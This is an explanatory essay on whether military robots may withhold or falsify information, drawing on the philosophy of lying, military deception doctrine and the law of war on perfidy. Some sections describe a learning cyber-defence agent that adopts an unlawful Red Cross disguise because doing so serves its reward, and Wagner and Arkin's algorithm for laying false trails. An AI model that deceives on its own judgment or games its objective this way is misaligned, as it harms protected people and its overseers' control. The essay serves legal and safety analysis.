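# Should military robots be allowed to withhold or falsify information?

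## What is the difference between withholding, misleading and lying when a robot does it?

Military robots are uncrewed machines that carry supplies, keep watch, clear mines or fight, with varying degrees of human direction. Many hold information an enemy would want, such as routes, unit positions and timings, and anyone who gets hold of a robot with a speech or text interface can question it. Whether the robot may withhold this information or give false information instead is a legal and engineering question as much as a moral one.

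Armies have always hidden and faked things, but roboticists came to the subject late. Arkin's *The Ethics of Robotic Deception* describes research at the Georgia Institute of Technology, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, on when and how a robot should deceive. Time magazine listed the work among the top 50 inventions of 2010, while critics complained that the researchers had made a terrible mistake. Arkin suspects that reactions differed because people accept deception in war but dislike it nearly everywhere else. People, including philosophers, computer scientists and staff officers, also mean different things by "deception".

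### The supply robot

In a hypothetical case, a driverless supply robot runs between a depot and an infantry battalion. Its memory contains the battalion's location, a wood north of a river, and the time it will move out, four in the morning. The robot has a microphone, a loudspeaker and software that can hold a conversation.

Five people question the robot. An enemy officer whose patrol has captured it asks where the battalion is. A friendly soldier from another unit, who isn't cleared to see the movement order, asks the same thing out of curiosity. The battalion's commander asks for an account of the night's work. A civilian on the road asks whether there are soldiers ahead. Months later, an investigator trying to find out why shells hit a farm south of the river asks what the robot told the others.

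In the first case, where the enemy officer questions the robot, it can stay silent or say that it will neither confirm nor deny the presence of troops, which leaves open whether any are there. It can say "My last delivery was south of the river", which is true because it dropped off some fuel there that afternoon, but which encourages the officer to look in the wrong place. It can also say "The battalion is south of the river", which is false. If its sensors detect the patrol before it is captured, it can turn south without saying anything and leave wheel tracks leading to an empty wood.

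### What counts as a lie

No definition of lying is universally accepted, but the most widely accepted one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Setting aside for now whether a machine can believe or intend anything, only one of the robot's five replies, "The battalion is south of the river," meets all four conditions.

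The first condition requires a statement, which must use conventional signs such as speech, Morse code or an agreed gesture. Wheel tracks are not conventional signs, so the decoy trail is not a lie, even if it fools the patrol. The second condition concerns what the speaker believes, not the facts. The encyclopedia's example is Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War sends his interrogators to a cemetery, believing that his comrade is hiding elsewhere. The comrade is in the cemetery, so the prisoner betrays him with a statement that is true but still a lie. The robot could do the same if the battalion had crossed the river and the robot's files had not been updated. Conversely, a robot that gives its own commander a position from an outdated map is mistaken, not lying.

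The addressee condition matters for radio. Suppose two robots exchange false positions over a channel they expect the enemy to monitor. Under the traditional definition, the robots have not lied to the enemy, because they did not address the enemy. Some philosophers disagree and count the intended eavesdropper as a victim of the lie.

Deception is broader than lying in that it requires no statement and no falsehood. Someone can deceive a thief by packing a suitcase for a holiday they won't take, or by saying something true that suggests something false, which philosophers call a palter. But deception is also narrower because, on the usual account, it has to succeed. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but if a robot lays a trail to an empty wood and an officer sees through it, the robot has only attempted to deceive him.

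Withholding means intentionally not offering information that would help someone gain a true belief or correct a false one. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) takes this definition from the philosopher Thomas Carson. Staying silent and replying "neither confirm nor deny" are both forms of withholding.

### Where the definitions part ways

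Philosophers disagree most about silence. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count it as deception to let someone continue with a false belief, or even without a true one. Critics answer that being ignorant differs from being wrong. If someone has no idea which city is the capital of Estonia, they argue, leaving him uninformed does not deceive him, because he doesn't hold a false belief such as that the capital is Riga. The philosopher Joseph Ellin takes a middle position. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* reproduces a passage in which he treats deliberate withholding as deception when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion.

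Ellin's test gives sensible results for the supply robot. If the friendly soldier gets no answer and knows no more than before, nobody has deceived him. If the enemy officer already thinks the battalion is south of the river and takes the robot's silence as confirmation, the silence may have deceived him, provided someone meant it to.

Silence can be a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1987 California case in which a prospective juror stayed silent and kept his hand down when questions were asked. The law treated his silence as a negative answer, and he was guilty of perjury. Military reporting often relies on similar conventions. If a robot and its commander have agreed that no message means no trouble, a captured robot that deliberately sends no message has told the commander something false. Its silence towards the enemy officer asserts nothing, because they have no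 such agreement.

Writers disagree less about palters, which are true statements meant to mislead. Most distinguish them from lies, but Sissela Bok and some others call any intentionally deceptive statement a lie, even if it is true. Military writers draw a similar distinction. In a monograph for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, Caddell separates fabrication, such as dummy weapons and false orders, from manipulation, which uses partial truths.

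Some philosophers define lying partly by the hearer's rights. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, held that a lie violates the hearer's right to exercise his own judgment, and that a person can forfeit this right. Kant gives the example of a robber who takes his victim by the throat and asks where the money is. He holds that the answer "I have no money" is not a lie, because the robber knows that he has no right to demand the truth. Carson reaches a similar result by counting a false statement as a lie only if the speaker vouches for its truth. Hardened negotiators don't vouch for the prices they state, since each expects the other to misstate his. By these standards, the robot's false answer to its captor might not be a lie, but the same answer to the civilian would be.

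If lying is wrong by definition, we cannot ask whether a given lie was justified. That definition is a tempting way to excuse deception in war, but critics object that one can surely lie to a would-be murderer, whether or not one should. It is better to define the terms without judging the acts. Withholding means keeping back information without asserting anything false. Lying means asserting something one believes is false so that the hearer will believe it. Deceiving means causing or sustaining a false belief by any means, including true statements and decoys. A single act can fall under two of these headings, as the silence before the enemy officer was both withholding and deceiving.

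### Hiding the true and showing the false

Military theorists divide the subject differently. J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley define deception as "the distortion of perceived reality" and hold that it can be achieved only by dissimulation, which hides what is true, or simulation, which shows what is false. Each has three varieties. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adopts their work for computer science.

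In EUvsDisinfo's summary of Whaley's scheme, masking hides a thing by making it invisible and repackaging hides it by disguise. Dazzling, the third way to hide it, confuses the observer. For the supply robot, masking could mean a camouflage net, repackaging could mean ammunition in ration crates, and dazzling could mean twenty robots leaving the depot in twenty directions. The other three methods show something false. A second robot might mimic the first one's radio signals, engineers might invent a convoy out of canvas and timber, and the trail to the empty wood would serve as a decoy. Planners use the six methods together. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) describes how the planner works out what pattern the real operation makes, decides what to add or remove, and then builds a plausible pattern for the false one.

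The distinction between hiding and showing differs from the distinction between silence and falsehood. Packing shells in ration crates hides the shells by displaying something false. A camouflage net asserts nothing, yet it leads the pilot overhead to believe that the wood is empty. Bell and Whaley therefore use "deception" for a good deal of concealment that a philosopher might call keeping someone in the dark, and computer scientists who borrow their scheme use the word the same way.

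Another military distinction concerns the target's state of mind. Militaire Spectator's *The art of deception revisited* contrasts deception that increases ambiguity, so that the target spreads his forces to cover every possibility, with deception that makes him "quite certain, very decisive and absolutely wrong". A refusal to answer leaves the enemy officer unsure, though on its own it adds no false leads. The answer "south of the river" is meant to make him certain. The same article explains that silence can be very effective when the target already has a theory, because sustaining a belief is generally easier than planting one. At Gaines' Mill in 1862, for example, the Confederate general John Magruder kept small units moving noisily so that his opponent, who feared an overwhelming force, would go on fearing it.

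### Deception without intention

All these accounts assume that someone wants to mislead. The definition Arkin uses for robots, which comes from a 1988 paper by Charles Bond and Michael Robinson, mentions neither belief nor intention: "deception simply is a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Bond and Robinson were writing about evolution, and their cases include plants and fireflies as well as people. An insect that looks like a twig deceives birds without planning to, because its appearance gives them false information and insects that look that way get eaten less often. The benefit only has to hold over the long run, so a twig-like insect that gets eaten anyway still counts.

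Camouflage paint, a radar decoy and a ten-line program that answers every query with "no units in this area" therefore all meet the definition. It is appealing because engineers can apply it without a theory of machine minds.

This definition fits robots less neatly than insects. When the supply robot misleads the patrol, the benefit goes to its principal (the commander or army it acts for) rather than to the robot, so "communicator" has to cover both. The definition also counts some accidents as deception. If a faulty fuel gauge always read low and so got the robot to the front of the queue at the depot, it would be deceiving the depot. Whaley's typology would class this as misrepresentation, his term for a false impression that others cause unintentionally. The definition also excludes plain silence, because a robot that sends nothing has communicated nothing.

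### Can a machine without beliefs lie?

On the traditional definition, a speaker lies only if it believes a statement is false and intends the hearer to accept it. On one common analysis, even making a statement requires an intention about how the hearer will understand the words. If a robot has no beliefs or intentions, it cannot lie or, on that analysis, make a statement, but the sounds from its loudspeaker can still mislead people.

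A person may still have lied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that one person can lie to another through something that is not a person, as when a customer enters false answers at a bank's cash machine. A staff officer who loads "south of the river" into the robot as a cover story, a false but plausible answer in place of a secret, lies to the enemy through the robot. This analysis works well for stored answers but badly when the officer's only instruction was "protect the movement order" and the software composed the sentence itself, because no human ever had that sentence in mind.

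Definitions based on the function of behaviour give the opposite answer. David Livingstone Smith counts as lying any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or to deprive them of true information. Machines can lie by this definition, because they have functions. Some engineers already use the word this way. In *WiP*, a work-in-progress paper on defending computer networks, Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues (2024) use "lies" for a computer's false responses to questions or requests, such as telling an intruder that the network is down. They consider these lies useful because computers are usually so accurate about themselves. But Smith's definition has a serious problem here. A silent robot deprives someone of true information, so the definition removes the distinction between withholding and lying.

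Logicians have found a workable middle course. Heidenreich reviews attempts to define lying for software agents and finds that a formula by Chiaki Sakama and colleagues meets all the philosophical conditions. Write r for the robot, o for the officer and p for "the battalion is south of the river". The robot lies if

C(r, o, p) ∧ B(r, ¬p) ∧ I(r, B(o, p))

A robot lies to an officer when it communicates a statement p, believes that p is false, and intends the officer to believe p. A similar definition covers what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, in which the speaker believes neither p nor its negation. A robot would be doing this if it had no record of the battalion's position but its language software confidently gave a location anyway.

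The logic leaves open whether B and I represent anything like human mental states. For a robot, B can stand for the contents of its records and I for the goal that led it to select the sentence, both of which an engineer can inspect. An investigator can then check whether the output contradicted the records, and whether the software chose it because of the belief it would produce. An investigator may well be able to answer the first question from logs. The second is harder when the behaviour comes from training, since there may be no line of code that corresponds to the goal. Still, a commander can use these definitions to write a rule against false answers, even if philosophers disagree about machine minds.

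### Secrecy and deception in military practice

Armed forces already distinguish withholding from misleading. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-06.11* lists both military deception, which misleads an enemy by manipulation, distortion or falsification, and operations security (OPSEC), which denies the enemy information critical to friendly operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.3* gives intentions, timing, logistic capabilities, and forces assigned and in reserve as examples of critical information. The supply robot carries much the same information in its memory. OPSEC also covers indicators, which are visible signs from which an enemy could work out a secret. For example, a robot that says nothing could still reveal a planned night move by making three extra fuel runs beforehand.

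OPSEC works if the enemy learns nothing. Military deception, in the US definition that Landsborough and colleagues quote, is meant to make enemy decision-makers act, or fail to act, in a way that helps the mission. If the captured robot's story leads the patrol's superiors to shell the wrong side of the river, the deception has worked. It may not have worked if they believe the story but stay where they are.

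Withholding and deception overlap in practice. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Operations Security and Deception* (2023) covers both, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat deception in support of operations security (OPSEC) as one of the countermeasures available to OPSEC planners. But the two require different permissions. Department of Defense policy gives all its personnel a standing duty to keep essential secrets, while deception must be authorized. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center releases new Army-specific military deception doctrine* explains that the manual FM 3-13.4 divides deception into military deception, tactical deception and deception in support of OPSEC, each under different authorities. The contents of *FM 3-13.4* also include plan approval and legal considerations, since the law of war permits some tricks and forbids others. A robot that stays silent under questioning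 is therefore doing what every private must do, while one that improvises a false troop position is doing something for which a human planner would need approval.

Secrecy towards one's own side has separate rules. A clearance is an official decision, after vetting, that a person may receive secrets up to a certain level. Under the need-to-know rule, even a cleared person gets only the secrets that the job requires, so a colonel with the highest clearance but no part in the move is not entitled to know the departure time. The friendly soldier in the example lacks the necessary clearance. The battalion's commander meets both requirements, and the investigator should too, once someone has given him the case and the access that goes with it.

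Both rules determine who may receive a secret, but they do not allow the robot to give a false answer to the people they exclude. The robot may refuse to tell the friendly soldier where the battalion is, but falsely telling him that it is south of the river would need some other justification. Military deception does not provide one, because by definition it targets the adversary.

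## What does the law of war let a robot hide or fake?

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, lets armed forces deceive an enemy about their location, strength and plans. It forbids them to kill him by deceiving him about legal protection, for instance by pretending to surrender and then opening fire. No treaty sets separate rules for robots that deceive, so the supply robot's answers to the enemy officer fall under rules that states wrote with soldiers in mind.

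The central text is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that works to protect war victims, publishes the treaty as *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977).

### The elements of perfidy

Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. An act is perfidious if it invites an adversary to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, "with intent to betray that confidence". The article's examples are pretending to surrender or to want to negotiate under a flag of truce, to be wounded or sick, to be a civilian, or to have protected status by using the signs, emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or of states outside the conflict.

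A similar rule exists in customary law, which comes from states' consistent practice and binds them whether or not they have signed a treaty. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the Cyber Law Toolkit's online guide to the law on cyber operations, splits the rule into four conditions. A deception must meet all four to count as prohibited perfidy.

The protection has to come from the law of war. If the patrol lets the robot pass because it broadcasts that it is carrying soldiers' letters home, the patrol does so out of decency, since no rule protects a military vehicle for carrying letters. The deception must also invite the adversary to rely on the protection, and the deceiver must intend to betray him. If a robot broadcasts a medical code because of a wiring fault, that intent is missing. Finally, the betrayal must lead to an adversary's death or injury or, on some readings, his capture. Damage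 to property is not enough, so a robot that feigned surrender to reach and blow up an unguarded bridge would not breach Article 37, though it might breach other rules.

States disagree about whether the ban on perfidy covers capture. Article 37 includes it, and the ICRC holds that customary law does too. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, takes a narrower view. Its Law of War Manual, as the Cyber Law Toolkit quotes it, prohibits using perfidy "to kill or wound the enemy" and adds that inviting an enemy's confidence in order to capture him might not be prohibited. Case Matrix Network notes that the crime of treachery in the Statute of the International Criminal Court also covers killing and wounding but not capture.

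In *Law-of-War Perfidy*, Watts (2014) complains that states have narrowed the prohibition over time, turning a principle any soldier could understand into a formula for legal advisers. Article 37 does not cover what he calls "simple perfidy", meaning betrayals that bring a military advantage but cause no death, injury or capture.

The formula is also awkward to program, because a robot making a false claim of protection cannot determine whether anyone will die as a result. A rule that a machine could reliably follow would have to forbid every false claim of protection, regardless of the result, which is stricter than the treaty.

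### What the law allows

Under the second paragraph of Article 37, ruses of war "are not prohibited". A ruse is an act meant to mislead an adversary or make him act recklessly. It must not break any other rule of the law of war or invite his confidence in protection under that law. The paragraph's examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

The permission is much older than the Protocol. *Deception (Rules 57–65)* (2012), a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law, traces it back through the Hague Regulations to the Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in the American Civil War. The study finds that the permission applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, it finds the same for the ban on perfidy.

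Article 37 lists misinformation among the permitted ruses, so a robot may lie to the enemy as well as hide information. The article doesn't distinguish between silence, a misleading truth and a falsehood. Whether a deception is lawful depends on what it is about. A lie about a battalion's position is a ruse, while a white flag can be part of a perfidious attack even if nobody speaks.

The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 15*, a set of worked cases by Kubo Mačák and Jonathan Horowitz, applies this to computers. In one case, a state builds a honeynet, a group of decoy systems that looks like a military network, so that enemy hackers will waste time on it. Mačák and Horowitz find this lawful because the decoys pose as military systems, and real military systems have no special protection.

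### The separate ban on misusing emblems

A disguise that is not perfidy can still be unlawful. Article 38 of the Protocol and matching customary rules forbid improper use of the red cross and red crescent, the white flag, the emblem for cultural property, the UN emblem and internationally recognized distress signals. Improper use means any use other than the intended one or, for the UN emblem, any use the UN has not authorized. Such use is unlawful even if no one is killed or deceived.

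Another of Mačák and Horowitz's cases shows how the two rules differ. A state hacks a Red Cross phone app and announces that aid workers will hand out supplies beside a bridge. Thousands of civilians crowd the approach, so enemy reinforcements can't cross, and soldiers on the far bank die. The operation probably violates the ban on misusing the Red Cross name and emblem, but it isn't perfidy, because the message won the confidence of civilians and not of an adversary.

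A party to a conflict may not use the national emblems of neutral states at all, but the rules on the enemy's emblems are looser. Article 39 of the Protocol bans using the enemy's flags, insignia or uniforms during attacks or in order "to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations". The United States and Canada read the ban as covering attacks only. On their reading, a supply robot could fly the enemy's flag to get past a checkpoint if it wasn't taking part in an attack, but a party to the Protocol that accepts the wider wording could not use the flag this way.

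The British and American manuals exclude an enemy's codes, passwords and countersigns from the ban, on the ground that armed forces should expect such tricks and guard against them. A robot that answers a sentry's challenge with a stolen password is therefore using an ordinary ruse.

### Applying the rules to the supply robot

The robot may lawfully conceal the battalion's position by staying silent, refusing to confirm or deny it, or erasing its own memory, because the law of war imposes no general duty to tell an enemy where one's troops are. The law does restrict the means of concealment. For example, troops may hang a camouflage net over the wood, but putting a red cross on the net would be an improper use of the emblem.

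The robot may also give a false position. "The battalion is south of the river" is misinformation about a military fact, and it remains a ruse even if the patrol then walks into an ambush and dies. If the robot instead says "There is only a field hospital in the wood north of the river", it invites the officer to believe that he must not attack, because a field hospital has legal protection. If the battalion then uses his restraint to surprise and kill his men, all the elements of perfidy are present.

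A false position can also endanger people outside the exchange. Article 57 of the Protocol requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians, including the people on the farm south of the river. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, considers tricks that make an enemy's AI targeting system detect targets that aren't there. He argues that anyone who uses such a trick has an attacker's legal duties if harm to someone is reasonably foreseeable. His argument concerns manipulated software, not a lie to an officer, who can still check before he fires. But a planner who picks the farm as the false location would still have trouble claiming to have taken constant care.

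Faking a future plan is lawful too, since the treaty expressly allows mock operations. Hitoshi Nasu gives an example in *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare*, a post on Articles of War, the blog of the Lieber Institute at West Point. In May 2021 Israeli forces reportedly spread false information that troops were advancing into Gaza, to lure Hamas fighters into tunnels and attack them there. The robot may likewise tell the officer that the battalion will move at noon when it will move at four in the morning. But it may not falsely promise that the battalion will surrender so that the battalion can kill the men who come to accept.

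Faking a surrender is the standard example of perfidy, but the case is less clear when a robot does it. Surrender protects people, and an uncrewed vehicle carries none. If enemy soldiers know the vehicle is empty, one could argue that its surrender does not lead them to believe they must hold fire. That argument fails if the robot claims to surrender on behalf of its battalion, or if the soldiers think there is a driver inside. Using a white flag to gain a military advantage is improper even if nobody is deceived.

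A robot posing as an ambulance breaks the law as soon as it displays the red cross. Article 21 gives medical vehicles the same protection as mobile medical units, but a robot delivering ammunition does not qualify. If it only makes the delivery, it has misused the emblem. If it uses the disguise to get close and kill, it also commits perfidy. The Protocol restricts medical aircraft further. Article 28 forbids using them to collect or transmit intelligence, so even a genuine ambulance drone breaks the law if it reports enemy positions on its way home.

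A robot painted to look like a civilian delivery van may be lawful or unlawful, depending on how the disguise is used. Article 38 doesn't apply, because civilian status has no emblem. Feigning civilian status is unlawful mainly when the purpose is to kill, injure or capture, so disguising an unarmed robot only to keep it from being shot at is closer to camouflage. If the same vehicle carried a hidden machine gun, using the disguise to kill someone would be perfidy.

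### When the machine finds the forbidden trick itself

In all these cases a human chooses the deception. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Articles of War, 2025), Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese describe how a machine might adopt an unlawful deception that no human chose. Their example is an autonomous cyber defence agent, software that detects attacks on a military network and decides how to respond. Designers may train such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which they set a goal, such as minimising successful attacks, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions serve that goal.

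Kwik and Wiese argue that the agent will make the network look like an ICRC asset if doing so reduces attacks from a law-abiding opponent. Its data may show that attackers strike ICRC systems less often than others, or it may read online that the ICRC's status gives "protection". Its ordinary tools include cyber camouflage, such as decoys that resemble another organisation's systems.

An agent built only to minimise the number of successful attacks it expects will choose whichever disguise does that best, which may well be the red cross. Its objective does not include the damage to real hospitals and aid workers when attackers stop believing the emblem.

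Kwik and Wiese present an argument, not an experiment. How likely the outcome is depends on how the agent is trained. An agent that learns only in simulation will discover the disguise only if its simulated attackers spare the Red Cross, because otherwise it earns no reward for using it. An agent that also draws on written text could get the idea without that experience, since the ICRC's legal protection is public knowledge.

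The designers never thought of the trick, and the operators may not know that the agent is using it, so nobody intends to betray anyone. But Kwik and Wiese read the ban on misusing the emblem as absolute, requiring neither intent nor a successful deception. On that reading, a state whose network displays the emblem is in breach even if its operators didn't know. The ban on perfidy hardly applies, because a purely defensive agent doesn't kill, injure or capture anyone.

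Intent becomes important once the machine is armed. Suppose a combat robot learns that enemy gun crews hold fire whenever it broadcasts a medical code, and then uses the pause to shoot them. Article 37 binds states and the people who act for them, and a court cannot punish a robot, even if one could say that the robot intended this in the limited sense that its learned goal led it to select the signal.

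Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, limits its definition of AI-to-AI perfidy to deliberate bad faith by the humans who design, deploy or direct a system. It leaves open what should happen when the behaviour emerges from learning, and whether foreseeability or recklessness should then be enough. White and his co-authors also warn that a state could excuse a designed deception as an accident of training, and that disproving this would take forensic access to the system and knowledge of how its makers built it.

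Evidence could limit this excuse, though. In his earlier article, Kwik notes that criminal courts already infer intent from outward facts, and he suggests using a system's technical features in the same way. A training objective that rewarded the robot for making enemy guns hold fire during medical broadcasts would be strong evidence of intent, as would a test report that recorded the behaviour before the robot went into service. An operator who reads the log after the first such attack and sends the robot out again unchanged can hardly claim that a second one was an accident.

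States can catch the problem earlier, because Article 36 of the Protocol requires them to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". A serious review of a robot that learns would have to test whether it comes to favour protected disguises when they work. Kwik and Wiese propose additional supervised training, in which humans mark the internet domains, signs and addresses that an agent must not imitate. They admit that this is technically difficult because these agents have so many possible actions.

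It is also unclear what belongs on the list. The drafters had painted crosses and cloth flags in mind, and lawyers still debate whether an internet address or metadata can count as a protected sign. The ICRC is developing an Authenticated Digital Emblem, which uses certificates that agents are very unlikely to be able to forge.

### Can software trust a signal?

White, Kwik and Velenczei begin with a case in which a machine is deceived. At dusk, a surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested road. The vehicles broadcast humanitarian transponder codes, move like an evacuation and match entries in a protected registry, so the system classifies them as medical. A second system, which controls the guns, accepts the classification and holds fire. But the vehicles are uncrewed carriers, and they release loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) that kill some of the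 defenders.

No human misread a signal, which matters because Article 37 concerns acts that invite an adversary's confidence and "lead him to believe" something about protection. *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, which Velenczei wrote before she joined White and Kwik, argued that belief and confidence are subjective mental states that AI systems lack. Deceiving an autonomous system may therefore not legally be perfidy, although she noted an emerging debate about treating a machine's functional decisions as a kind of belief. Kwik had also preferred to read "adversary" as meaning a human, writing that machines "cannot be fooled into anything" because they only execute their programming.

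Experts on cyber operations had already disagreed about whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy. In another case from Cyber Law Toolkit, hackers send a false medical authorisation to an enemy commander's insulin pump, which accepts it and delivers a fatal overdose. No human judges whether the authorisation is genuine. Some experts hold that the confidence of a computer system is enough for perfidy, while others say a human must be involved.

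In the 2026 article, Kwik and Velenczei each reverse their earlier position and join White in defending what they call a functional approach to reliance. On this approach, a system relies on a signal if the signal causes it to behave as the law requires towards a protected person or object. So when the guns hold fire because the software labelled the convoy medical, the deceivers have exploited legal restraint just as if they had fooled a human gunner.

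Armies have to build systems that recognise and respect protected status. White and his co-authors mainly argue that if an enemy could lawfully exploit this, the systems that comply best would be the easiest to attack, and states would have a reason to make their machines ignore medical signals. They call this a compliance paradox. The law forbids perfidy for the same reason, because a gunner who can't trust white flags will shoot at people who raise them. Software could make the damage worse, as a trick that works on one system can work on a whole fleet.

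William Boothby, a writer on weapons law, has suggested that machines may in some ways be harder to deceive because they feel no pity for the wounded. White and his co-authors reply that the relevant trait is predictability, not pity. If a system applies a rule every time, an enemy can probe it until he knows exactly what makes it hold fire.

Although the functional view better fits the law's purpose, the human-mind view better fits its wording, which matters especially in a criminal trial, where judges read offences narrowly. One way to reconcile them is to look for the human belief earlier. The officers who programmed the guns to spare medical vehicles trusted medical signals when they set that rule, and the convoy betrayed their trust even though they were asleep when it arrived. This works less well for the insulin pump, whose manufacturer was probably thinking about patient safety, not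 the law of war.

The dispute matters more for some signals than for others. The Protocol extends its rules against misusing emblems to distinctive signals, and Kwik and Wiese think those rules apply whether a human or a machine is deceived. A convoy that misuses a recognised medical signal would therefore be in breach even if it deceived only a machine.

The gap in the law concerns inputs that mean nothing to a human. Kwik describes how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle whose surface pattern made Google's image classifier identify it as a rifle, with about 90% certainty. An enemy could design a similar pattern, or a burst of apparent radio noise, that makes a targeting system detect an ambulance. Such a signal contains no cross or recognised code, so the emblem rules may not cover it, and only the functional reading of perfidy would.

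According to Kwik, a pattern like this resembles camouflage if it only makes the system overlook a truck, but an intent to abuse legal protection is much easier to prove if the pattern makes the system label the truck "ICRC personnel".

### Deepfaked orders and surrenders

A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered recording in which a real person appears to say or do something they never said or did. It gives a robot a powerful way to lie because the robot can imitate the voice of someone the enemy already obeys.

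In *"Deepfakes" and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2020), Eric Jensen and Summer Crockett imagine a commander under heavy attack who receives a fake video of his chief of defence. In it, the chief announces that the enemy has agreed to surrender and orders the commander to stand his forces down. Enemy troops walk into the city and then attack. Jensen and Crockett classify this as perfidy because the attack depends on the victims' respect for the law on surrender. They consider a fake message a lawful ruse if it only sends troops or supplies to the wrong place.

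Akkuş (2025), in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, takes a stricter view of fake orders. He argues that if a deepfaked commander sends soldiers to an exposed position where the enemy kills or captures them, the deception could meet the criteria for perfidy. It would certainly meet the condition about results. But the soldiers trusted the voice because they thought it was their commander's, and a commander's order neither gives them protection under the law of war nor obliges them to protect anyone else. Because the deception doesn't exploit trust in those legal protections, the fake order belongs with the stolen password, and Jensen and Crockett have the better argument.

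Akkuş's own example supports the same conclusion. An army broadcasts that most of the men have left a village, then ambushes the force that comes to capture it. Akkuş writes that this is perfidy under a literal reading of Article 37, but concedes that the defenders could probably justify it as a ruse, because the attackers did not enter the village relying on legal protection.

The supply robot could therefore lawfully imitate the voice of the patrol's colonel and order the patrol south into an ambush. But if it used the same voice to announce that its own battalion had surrendered and was waiting to be disarmed, and the battalion then killed the patrol, the robot's side would have committed perfidy. If the battalion instead captured the patrol without hurting anyone, the fake surrender would still violate Article 37, but the American reading may permit it.

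A deepfake may also reach people it wasn't meant for. In Jensen and Crockett's story, civilians hear of the surrender and leave their shelters just before the attack, so the deceivers may have breached their duty of constant care. A fake warning of a nuclear strike, made to cause panic, could violate the separate ban on spreading terror among civilians. Both risks grow when the message is sent on social media instead of a military channel.

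### The captured robot and the prisoner of war

A human driver in the robot's place would have rights under questioning. Article 17 of the Third Geneva Convention (1949) requires a prisoner of war to give his surname and first names, rank, date of birth and service number, or equivalent information. He may withhold everything else. His captors may not torture or coerce him to get it, or threaten or punish him for refusing to answer. A prisoner who refuses even the identifying facts risks losing the privileges of his rank.

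If a captured private does not have to tell the enemy his unit's position or plans, it would be odd to require a robot to reveal the same information. The Convention does not require a robot to identify itself either, but a designer might still have it state that it is uncrewed military equipment, so that nobody risks their life trying to rescue a driver.

But a prisoner's right to silence is a personal right, and a robot has none. A captured military robot is enemy equipment, which its captors may keep as war booty. They may open it, copy its memory, and ask its software the same question thousands of times in different words. Article 17 forbids captors to force answers out of a prisoner, whereas a robot's refusal protects the battalion only if its encryption holds and its answers give nothing away.

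## How do machines mislead an opponent, and how well does it work?

Much of the engineering research on machine deception concerns hiding places, false trails and routes rather than speech. In experiments, simple tricks work well on opponents who trust what they see, but results against suspicious opponents are more mixed. In the largest trial, professional testers tried to break into a computer network that contained decoys.

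Wagner and Arkin presented an early algorithm for deception in *Acting Deceptively*, a 2011 paper from the Navy-funded research at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Their running example is a valuable robot at a military base that attackers are about to overrun. If the attackers find the robot, they gain its hardware and information, so it has to hide and, if possible, send them the wrong way. Wagner and Arkin argue that the robot can do this well only if it has some knowledge of the attackers. Green paint, for example, won't hide it from a searcher who uses infrared.

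### Choosing a false trail

Suppose the robot can hide in one of three corridors, and an enemy soldier has time to search only one. Wagner and Arkin describe the situation with an outcome matrix, a table of what each side gains or loses from every combination of actions. The soldier scores +10 if he finds the robot and −10 if he doesn't, and the robot scores the opposite. The size of these numbers is arbitrary.

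The robot hides on the left. The true matrix, which only the robot has, describes the real situation, where the soldier would gain by searching left. The robot needs the soldier to act on a different table, the induced matrix, in which searching the left corridor looks like a waste of time. To build it, the program finds the search that would hurt the robot most, subtracts a fixed amount from the soldier's payoff for that search, and adds a fixed amount to his payoffs for the others. Both amounts were 20 in the simulations.

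| Soldier's choice | True payoff | Payoff the robot needs him to expect | Payoff he expects after false signals on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search left | +10 | −10 | −9.3 |
| Search centre | −10 | +10 | −9.3 |
| Search right | −10 | +10 | +8.6 |

The robot can't set the soldier's beliefs directly, so it has to find a signal that will have roughly the intended effect on them. It can leave muddy tracks, a heat source or a sound in any of the corridors. The program uses a Bayesian network (a diagram of what causes what, with a probability attached to each link) to predict what the soldier would conclude from each option. In one example, the heat, sound and tracks all point to the right-hand corridor, and the network gives a 93.1% probability that the robot is there and 3.45% for each of the other corridors.

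The last column of the table is calculated from those probabilities. A soldier who searches right expects a payoff of 0.931 × 10 − 0.069 × 10, or about +8.6, and one who searches left expects 0.0345 × 10 − 0.9655 × 10, or about −9.3. These payoffs don't match the induced matrix exactly, because the centre corridor now looks as bad to the soldier as the left one, but he still goes right and the robot is safe. The program compares all the available signals and chooses the one whose predicted payoffs are closest to those in the induced matrix.

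Wagner and Arkin concede that predicting the soldier's reaction is the hardest step. He may know that robots leave false trails, the robot's designers may know that he knows, and so on without end. Wagner and Arkin's program covers only the first level, where the soldier trusts the tracks.

### Deciding when to deceive

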